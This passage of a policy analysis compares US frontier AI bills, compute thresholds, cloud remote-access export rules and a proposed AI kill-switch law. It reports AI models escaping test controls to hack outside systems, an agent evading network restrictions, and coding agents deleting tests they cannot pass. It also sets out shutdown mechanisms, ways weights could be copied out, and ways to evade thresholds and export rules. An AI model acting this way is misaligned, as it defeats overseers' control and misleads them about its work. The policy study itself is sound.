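| Large developer | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years |
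| Filing before development | None | Company details, renewed every two years | Company details, renewed every year |
| Report on a new model | At release | At release | At release |
| Risks of internal use | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Summary every three months |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
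| Ways to learn more | Attorney general's subpoenas | Further reporting duties by regulation | Unredacted copies of reports; access to outside assessments |
| Maximum penalty for most breaches | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |

The federal bill is stricter in most respects. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered at least some of OpenAI's hacks. Large developers would also need a yearly outside audit of whether they had followed their frameworks.

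Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to records, staff and systems, and would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, not only whether it had kept its promises. It would report to the company and the government at least every six months. This requirement is the bill's best chance of early warning, because a verifier could discover a training run while it was still going on.

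The registration requirement wouldn't give regulators notice of training runs because, as in New York, the filing describes the company and not its runs. A company that has just qualified as a large developer would also have 90 days to file, long enough to complete the 29-day example run three times. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, compared with $1,000 a day in New York. Over one such run, that comes to $290,000, while the cluster's chips cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each.

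This gap matters because the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to know about a training run before it finished in order to suspend it.

### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. A state could argue in court that duties already in force aren't "new", but the ban on enforcement and the sponsors' summary both suggest that the clause covers them.

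The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an earlier moratorium on state AI laws from a larger package (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt to block state AI laws, in that year's defense bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The next month, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

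The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The newer bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It doesn't affect laws that apply to everyone, so a state could presumably still sue an AI company for creating a public nuisance. That is one of California Attorney General Bonta's claims against OpenAI, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties.

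A company that reports incidents within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's, so the usual argument for a single national law, that companies can't follow 50 different ones, is weak against the present state laws. It would become stronger if more states passed conflicting laws. New York also has a milder solution for duplicate reports than a single national law, because its office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule as long as the company sends the state a copy.

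A more practical problem is that the bill, as drafted, could leave a period in which neither California nor the federal government could require incident reports. The ban on state laws has no separate start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The federal system for incident reports could take another 180 days, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Congress could easily prevent this gap by delaying the ban until the federal duties begin.

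Even with that correction, states could no longer respond when the federal rules became outdated. This is the bill's more serious drawback, because its compute threshold may be obsolete within a few years.

### A model just below 10^26

By the usual formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly ten times the EU threshold and 4% below the American one.

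The example cluster would need about 28 days for this run, and the developer would know from its plans that the run would pass the EU threshold. If the developer chose the model's size a month before starting, it would have to notify the Commission by about two weeks before training began. If it chose the size on the first day of training, the deadline would fall halfway through the run.

In the United States, this run alone would not make its owner a frontier developer, but its estimated compute falls short of the threshold by less than the formula's error. A more careful count for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of nearly the same size, was around 6% higher than the formula's result. The same correction here gives about 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Neither state law nor the federal bill specifies a counting method or a margin of error, so a developer this close to the threshold could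 choose the estimate it preferred.

The next stage of training would probably bring the model to 10^26 operations, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original run's total. The model needs only another 4 × 10^24 operations, which the cluster can perform in 28 hours. If the developer planned this further training from the start, it was a frontier developer under the state laws from the first day of training. California would still receive no notice of the run.

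The American texts are less clear when another company does the fine-tuning. They count the original run together with later changes that "the developer" makes to an existing model, so a small firm that adapts someone else's very large model might have to count all of that model's compute as its own. The Commission's guidelines treat the second company as a separate developer only if its changes took more than a third of the original compute. For this model, that threshold is 3.2 × 10^25 operations, or about nine days on the example cluster.

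### What a compute threshold misses

Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, but by the estimate cited earlier, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Training a model as capable as the one above would take 3.2 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Early in the third year, a developer could train it without reaching even the EU threshold. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses more of the models whose abilities worried regulators when they chose it.

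Cheaper, more plentiful chips have the opposite effect, because they let more developers afford 10^26 operations, including some whose models are well behind the frontier. The same threshold can cover too many unremarkable models and miss some dangerous ones.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can give the small model much of the large model's ability for less compute. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on them, the training takes 3 × 10^24 operations, well below every threshold. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter of the large model for each token, or 8 × 10^24 in total. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate such data, which brings the small model's total to 1.1 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. The American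 definitions don't mention generated data, and the total would be below their thresholds even if they counted it.

New York's original law covered distilled models, according to PYMNTS, but the amended version has no such clause. The FRONTIER Act mentions models trained on another model's outputs only in connection with emergency orders.

Reinforcement learning counts toward all the American thresholds, but the rules don't specify how much of its computation to include. A developer could argue that training includes only the computation used to adjust the weights, and not the computation used to generate the answers the model learns from. That seems a poor reading, because the model generates those answers only for training, but regulators should rule it out.

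No training threshold includes the compute that a finished model uses. Models can often solve harder problems if they work on them for longer, so a developer can make its system considerably more capable after training ends without coming any closer to a threshold. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes a million tokens while working on one problem, it uses about 8 × 10^17 operations. It would have to do this 120 million times to match the compute of its training run.

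### Revenue tests and adjustable thresholds

Laws can address these objections by looking at the company as well as the model. California and New York reserve most duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, which spares universities and small firms. PYMNTS reports that New York's original test was $100 million in total spending on training compute. Either test can identify companies likely to train powerful models even when a particular model's compute figures are doubtful. But both states apply their revenue test only to companies that have already met the compute test, so it can't cover a rich company whose model uses 9 × 10^25 operations.

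Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and nothing on sale could train one of the world's largest models and still count as a small developer in both states. The FRONTIER Act partly corrects this by including spending in its test, but it also requires $50 million in revenue over three years, so the same start-up would avoid the stricter duties there too. A rule that applied to developers with either high revenue or high spending would cover it.

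Another reply is to adjust the threshold as technology changes. The Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold and can designate individual models below it. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the federal threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. This would let the government exempt ordinary models as computing became cheaper. If efficient training made smaller runs dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law, and the states could not regulate those runs in the meantime.

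A duty to give notice before a training run can depend on how much compute the developer plans to use, which the developer roughly knows. It can't depend on the model's capabilities, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Some critics of compute thresholds would prefer to judge models by what they can do. This is a good idea for duties that apply at release, and the EU already allows it. A sensible law could therefore require a short notice before training runs above a fairly low compute threshold, and save audits and outside assessments for models that turn out to be capable enough to need them.

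## Cloud providers and remote access: monitoring those who rent compute

Developers count their own compute when they report a training run, but many of them rent the chips, so the company that runs the data center has a separate record of how many chips they used and for how long. The US government has tried twice to make use of this, first with a 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers and then with a November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

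### What an operator can see

Suppose a Chinese AI company's Singapore subsidiary rents 10,000 chips in a Malaysian data center. With the same chips and utilization as in the earlier examples, the subsidiary could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in about nine and a half months.

The chips' exporter knows which data-center company bought them, and a location check would confirm that they are in Malaysia. The operator knows far more because it has a contract with the subsidiary and sees which bank account pays the bills and which internet addresses the engineers log in from. It can also suspend the account within minutes.

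The operator can also use billing records to calculate the most compute a customer could have used. In 29 days, 10,000 chips can perform at most 2.5 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit ones. The operator can therefore rule out a run of 10^26 operations at its site that month without looking at the customer's work. It can't confirm a smaller run this way, because the chips may have been idle half the time.

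Other signs help to separate training from running a finished model. A customer who trains a large model needs all the chips on one fast network. The chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. The customer also saves checkpoints at regular intervals, each sending a burst of hundreds of gigabytes or more to storage. A customer who runs a finished model for the public can use scattered chips, exchanges small messages with many outside addresses, and is usually busier by day than at night.

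These signs are only suggestive. Generating synthetic data for a later training run looks like ordinary use, and tests by Rahman and Tajdari showed that a customer can disguise training. Their monitor also needs readings from the GPUs, which an operator may not get if it rents out whole machines and the customer controls all the software on them.

Without inspecting the work, the operator can't learn what data the model was trained on, what the model can do, or who will use it. Contracts commonly forbid inspection, and the confidential-computing features of recent chips are meant to stop the operator from reading the memory. The operator also doesn't know what the same customer is renting elsewhere.

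### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

Donald Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021 because hackers were renting American servers anonymously. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added a requirement to report large training runs. The Commerce Department combined the two in a rule it proposed in January 2024. *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*, by the law firm Blank Rome, covers the proposed rule and several other measures.

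The proposal resembled the "know your customer" rules for banks. American cloud providers, and the foreign companies that resell their services, would have had to find out whether each customer was foreign. They would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, phone number, email address, source of payment and the IP addresses used to log in. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would have kept these records for two years after an account closed and certified their procedures to the department every year.

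Separately, providers would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's transaction if it could result in a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the training run's estimated number of operations and expected start and end dates, and how the customer protected the model's weights.

Biden's order left the Commerce Department to decide which models required a report. Until it did, a report was due only if the training run used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a single-site cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. The 10,000 chips in the example have a tenth of that peak, so no run on them would have required a report, however long it lasted.

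In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports. The revocation did not cover the 2021 order on identity checks, but Commerce seems never to have finalized the rule.

Customer checks have since returned as conditions on particular exports. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company that wants to sell certain advanced chips to China must show that the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote users. The seller must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places. BIS also receives a description of the buyer's screening procedures, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. These checks cover far fewer customers than the 2024 proposal would have, but BIS can refuse an export license if the answers are unsatisfactory.

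### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026, BIS confirmed that selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary requires a license wherever the subsidiary is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Such a subsidiary could therefore rent 10,000 chips without a license but needed one to buy them.

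The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It attaches the license requirement to the chips and still doesn't define renting as an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The bureau decides applications case by case.

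"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the rule by deliberately not asking. The rule also requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The example chip performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 16,000. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, because it processes them twice as fast. It takes 750 of these chips to reach the threshold, and the customer with 10,000 has more than 13 times that many.

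TPP measures capacity rather than use, so a Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips for an hour exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 chips for a year does not. The second company performs about 600 times as many operations. The threshold is still low enough to hinder frontier training, because 750 chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

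After the chips arrive, a data center's owner or operator also needs a license for the change of use if the data center starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, even if the owner or operator had no part in the original export. A data center that was already doing so on 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or stop. The penalty in the text for doing neither is to "face future export restrictions". This would deter an operator that wants more Nvidia chips, but would do little to deter one that has all it needs. In the 90 days, the customer in the example could perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's threshold.

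The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. This spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it is the only part of the rule that depends on what the chips compute. To apply the exemption, an operator would have to inspect the customer's work, infer what it is from the outside, or trust the customer's description.

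A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this part if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption doesn't cover remote access, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license to serve the customer in the example.

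Commerce issued the rule without the usual advance notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Some of the rule may change. Morrison Foerster recommends that the industry consider commenting on the threshold, and calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

### What the defense bill would add

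Early in 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access itself under export controls, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defense bill released on 8 December would also control remote access, by directing the Commerce Department to require licenses for it.

This would matter even with the November rule in force, because a department can withdraw its own rules, while a later administration would need Congress to undo a statute. The November rule itself formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office and nobody ever enforced. Under that rule's guidance, cloud providers were supposed to ask whether a customer meant to export a trained model and to apply for a license if necessary, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's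 *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

A law on access could also close a gap in the November rule. If the Singapore subsidiary rented its 10,000 chips in Texas, nobody would have exported them, so the rule apparently wouldn't apply. The 2024 proposal would have covered the subsidiary, at least for the identity check.

### What officials would learn about the 10,000 chips

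| Fact | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does it apply in Malaysia? | Only if the provider is American or resells an American service | Yes, unless the chips run only a recommendation system |
| Customer's identity | On file with the provider | In the license application |
| Who is behind the customer | People who control it or own at least 25% | Location of the ultimate parent's headquarters |
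| Amount of compute | Not reported, as the cluster is too small | Capacity, compared with the threshold |
| Size and dates of the training run | Not reported, for the same reason | Not reported, unless BIS makes it a license condition |

The November rule is the more useful of the two for this customer, provided the operator applies for a license. But officials would still need the developer's own report or the operator's records to learn that the model had passed 10^25 operations on the 29th day.

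### Split orders and front companies

The customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting about 714 chips at each of 14 sites. The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

But if 14 unrelated operators each rented out 714 chips, they might not know about one another. Training one model across all 14 would be slow without low-bandwidth methods, though these are improving. Running a finished model or generating synthetic data is much easier to split, because chips at different sites hardly need to communicate. BIS could detect the pattern only by comparing customer records from all the operators, but an operator below the threshold doesn't have to file a license application.

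A front company is probably the easier method. The Chinese company could have a businessman in Singapore set up a firm with no Chinese parent, rent the chips and pass on the access. The rule also covers indirect access and computing "for" a Chinese company, but the operator has to notice the arrangement. A new firm with no products that pays for 10,000 chips in advance ought to arouse suspicion, as should engineers who log in from Beijing. But the engineers can hide their location with a relay in Singapore, and a salesman who earns a commission may not check carefully. The 25% test in the 2024 proposal had a similar weakness, because five partners with 20% each would pass it unless someone could show that one of them controlled the firm.

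Stan notes that US officials suspect a data-center company itself, Singapore's Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips. Customer checks do little if the company doing them is part of the scheme, so BIS would still need audits or informants. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

### Privacy, cost and other suppliers

Checking a customer's identity is less intrusive than inspecting its data, but the 2024 proposal would have required checks on every foreign customer, including someone renting one small server for a website. A minimum order of, say, 100 AI chips would have exempted nearly all of these customers and still covered each of the 14 split orders. The November rule concerns only large amounts of compute, though an operator still has to ask all its large customers who owns them so that it can identify the Chinese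 ones.

The rule will probably cost companies more in lost business than in paperwork. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The same source relays reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) similarly describes suppliers and investors pulling back from anything connected with China. The $12.58 billion figure is one firm's count after about two weeks, and some of the delayed business may resume once licenses arrive, but it suggests that companies are taking the rule seriously.

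SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may also move training to China and use data centers abroad to run finished models. They would have fewer or slower chips at home, which is the purpose of the rule. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) supports some restrictions but warns that badly designed ones harm American interests. The loss of information is one such harm, because a Malaysian operator that depends on Nvidia has reason to answer the US government's questions, while a Chinese operator using Huawei's chips does not.

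BIS could avoid some of that loss by attaching conditions to the license. It reviews applications individually, so it could let the customer keep its 10,000 chips if the operator reports their use every month and allows inspections. That would give American officials better information about a Chinese training run than any of the reporting laws would. Such licenses seem unlikely to be common, since the rule's stated purpose is to make such training harder.

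## The AI Kill Switch Act: a power to order a shutdown

Developers' reports and cloud records can alert officials to a dangerous model, but officials need legal authority to stop it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to slow or shut down a model after certain incidents. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would require AI companies to be able to stop their own models, but it would not require an off-switch in chips.

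The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats, who will then hold the majority, have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Lieu also says he would reject a federal law that stopped states from setting stricter rules, as the original FRONTIER Act would.

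### Which models and companies it covers

The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The 29-day run in the earlier examples takes about 69 million chip-hours, so it would cost about $139 million and qualify. At that price, the threshold equals about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same run would cost $69 million and no longer qualify.

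The amount of computing needed to reach a dollar threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. The bill doesn't specify whether to use prices at the time of training or current prices, so a model could conceivably drop out of coverage while still in use.

The bill covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition leaves a large gap. A model launched in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so that model couldn't bring its developer under the bill until 2028 at the earliest. A court might avoid this result by treating a company's successive models as one technology.

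The department could also close the gap itself, since the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that. It would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the models' importance to national security and how developers make the weights available. This gives the department a lot of freedom to change limits that Congress has just set.

### From an incident to an order

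The department would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. Its voluntary standards on how to do this would be due 90 days after that. The bill doesn't require companies to practice a shutdown, so a company might first discover a fault in its shutdown system during an emergency.

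Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- unintended behavior by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

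None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, which includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave in a controlled environment).

Only the second kind requires harm, so the government could act on an early warning. But the definition of loss of control is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a software test it can't pass, for example, has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. If this happened once in a million tasks and a company's models handled 100 million tasks a day, the company would have to send the department 100 reports a day. Companies would probably adopt a narrower reading, and each might choose a different one.

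An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a complete shutdown.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights and activity records, warns users where it can and confirms that it has carried out the order.
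4. The department verifies this through audits, technical data or an inspection, and reports the incident to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The request to the Secretary doesn't suspend the order. If the Secretary doesn't answer it within five days, the order stands.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the higher penalty and still earn money by keeping the model running. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, and executives would be more reluctant to defy a judge.

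Another clause weakens the penalties. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown system failed during an emergency could try to use this clause to avoid up to $600 million in penalties. Congress could prevent that by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

### The Hugging Face incident

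In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on 5 July, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It disclosed its role on 21 July, a week after Hugging Face reported the breach, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

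Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later and cited the breach as one reason for it. But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, so he probably had the text ready before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. That may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

The exclusion for testing is the main obstacle. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said that the breach occurred during "an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The company could therefore argue that it happened during structured testing. The department could reply that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment. That would be a good answer if the exclusion covered only red-teaming, but it also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI would probably have the easier case.

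The other obstacle is that OpenAI had not released the main model involved. The company first attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. In August it attributed most of the activity to a research model about the size of Sol that it didn't plan to release. Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude this model.

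The text can also be read differently, because it puts that condition in the definition of the company. OpenAI sells access to other models, which could make it a covered company, and its duties might then apply to every model it had developed above the $100 million threshold. Under the narrower reading, even Sol might not be covered if OpenAI launched it in 2026 and it had no revenue from the year before.

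If the bill had been in force and had covered the breach, OpenAI's report would have been due around 20 July, one day before the public announcement. By then an order would have been too late to stop the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the incident the company had stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. The department could still have checked that these jobs had stopped and made sure OpenAI preserved the evidence.

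Congress could fix the main problem by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. Companies could still provoke bad behavior in private without reporting it, but they would have to report an attack on an outside company.

### Stopping a hosted service

Customers of most leading models don't have a copy of the weights. Their software sends each request over the internet to servers run by the developer or a cloud partner. The developer can stop the service by refusing requests, canceling customers' access keys or removing the model from the servers. A customer's agent that depends on the model for each decision then stops at its next request.

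A shutdown doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A program it installed on another computer keeps running, and a payment it sent isn't reversed. If an agent has escaped and started using a different company's model, an order to the first company won't stop it. Investigators would also need the activity records that the bill makes companies preserve.

### Halting jobs inside a company

Research jobs are harder to stop because many teams write their own programs, some of which may lack a working stop function. OpenAI addresses this with a central system called Control Room, which it described in November 2026. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

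The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how this works. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests access to a model, the servers check whether it still has permission and reject the request if it doesn't. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which occurs because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject all requests from the jobs it covers.

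Control Room is therefore a dead-man's switch in software. A job's permission lasts for seconds, compared with about a week for Petrie's sample chip license. Permission can be this brief because OpenAI controls both the servers and the system that grants it. For the same reason, Control Room offers no protection if OpenAI doesn't want to stop.

The 35 seconds also don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September an OpenAI research agent got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. In August OpenAI had set a rule that teams should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

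The same report mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, the group would produce 17.5 million tokens in 35 seconds and 4.5 billion in two and a half hours. Quicker decisions would reduce the second figure much more than a faster switch, which would make little difference, but the only thing in the bill that would speed up decisions is the prospect of an order.

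OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes such controls among its safeguards for models in development. The bill's requirements mainly cover models in use. A company must be able to stop "inference", which means running a model to produce output. Reinforcement learning depends on inference, so it would stop too. But the initial training of a model on existing text, like the 29-day run on the example cluster, does not involve inference in this sense. The bill also requires the ability to "shut down" a covered technology, though it's doubtful whether an unfinished model counts as one. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly let the government suspend development.

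### Copied and openly released weights

Once somebody else has a copy of the weights, the developer can't switch that copy off. At 100 gigabits per second, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B could leave a data center through a single cable in about 65 seconds. A halt that takes 35 seconds might interrupt such a transfer if the order came at once, but not if the alert took 15 minutes.

The bill does little about this problem. It counts a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as loss of control, and it requires a company under an order to preserve the weights. But it doesn't require the company to find or delete copies elsewhere, which the company often couldn't do.

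Developers that publish their weights may not be covered, because the Act applies only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism". A download is hardly similar, since users run the model on their own machines. A large cloud company that hosts an open model could be covered if it earned enough from the model. An order would remove that source, but customers could switch to another host or run the model themselves. A stop function in the published files wouldn't help much, because users can edit the software.

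The bill's approach is much quicker to introduce and more selective than an off-switch in the chips, but it works only if the company named in the order controls the model. An off-switch could still stop a stolen or open model, provided the model was running on chips that had one.

### Emergency powers the government already has

The government has already stopped leading models without this bill. The bill's sponsors say in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Export law is poorly suited to a model that misbehaves while an American company runs it for American customers.

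Other emergency laws have similar limits. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communications facilities during war or the threat of war. Congress wrote that provision for telephones and telegraphs, and it is unclear whether it would cover an AI service. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand reports on training runs, is better suited to making companies supply something than to making them stop.

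The government can also ask a judge for an urgent order, but it normally has to show that the company is breaking a law. A president who ordered a shutdown without authority from Congress could lose in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without that authority, even during the Korean War.

Lieu therefore has a good argument for a specific law with a defined procedure. But his bill might not have covered the Anthropic case. An emergency order requires an incident, and a model's ability to hack isn't an incident if the model has done only what its developer or operator intended. Both cases the sponsors cite could fall outside their bill.

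### Mistaken and political orders

The Secretary can order a shutdown only in response to an incident, must act in proportion to it, and can be taken to court. Some critics think the bill gives the government too much power, but its wording doesn't support the claim in the subtitle of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". However, the bill defines loss of control so broadly that a Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find an incident that fits the definition.

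The required consultation is a weak safeguard because the president appoints all three officials, and the two whom the Secretary consults cannot veto an order. An order can also require the company to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. After a real incident, an administration could try to use this power to suspend a political opponent's account. A court might reject such an order as disproportionate, but perhaps only after an election.

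A mistaken order would be expensive even if the company won its appeal. If the company asked for reconsideration at the end of the 48 hours and the Secretary took all five days to answer, the model could be offline for a week. If that model earned $20 billion a year, the company would lose about $384 million in revenue, and the bill offers no compensation. Orders also have no expiry date. An emergency order issued without a hearing should at least lapse after, say, two weeks unless a judge extends it. The government could still act within minutes, but it would have to justify a long shutdown to a judge.

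The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that voters support making companies install a switch, but those voters may not want the Secretary to control it.

### Services that depend on the model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that rely on a model the government orders offline. A hospital that uses such a model to sort urgent messages might have only minutes to find a replacement. Another company's model may need different software, and its servers may not have enough capacity for everyone switching at once.

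The bill partly addresses this. When the department writes its rule, it must consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. An earlier version is probably the most practical backup because customers' software already works with it, but it may share the fault that led to the order.

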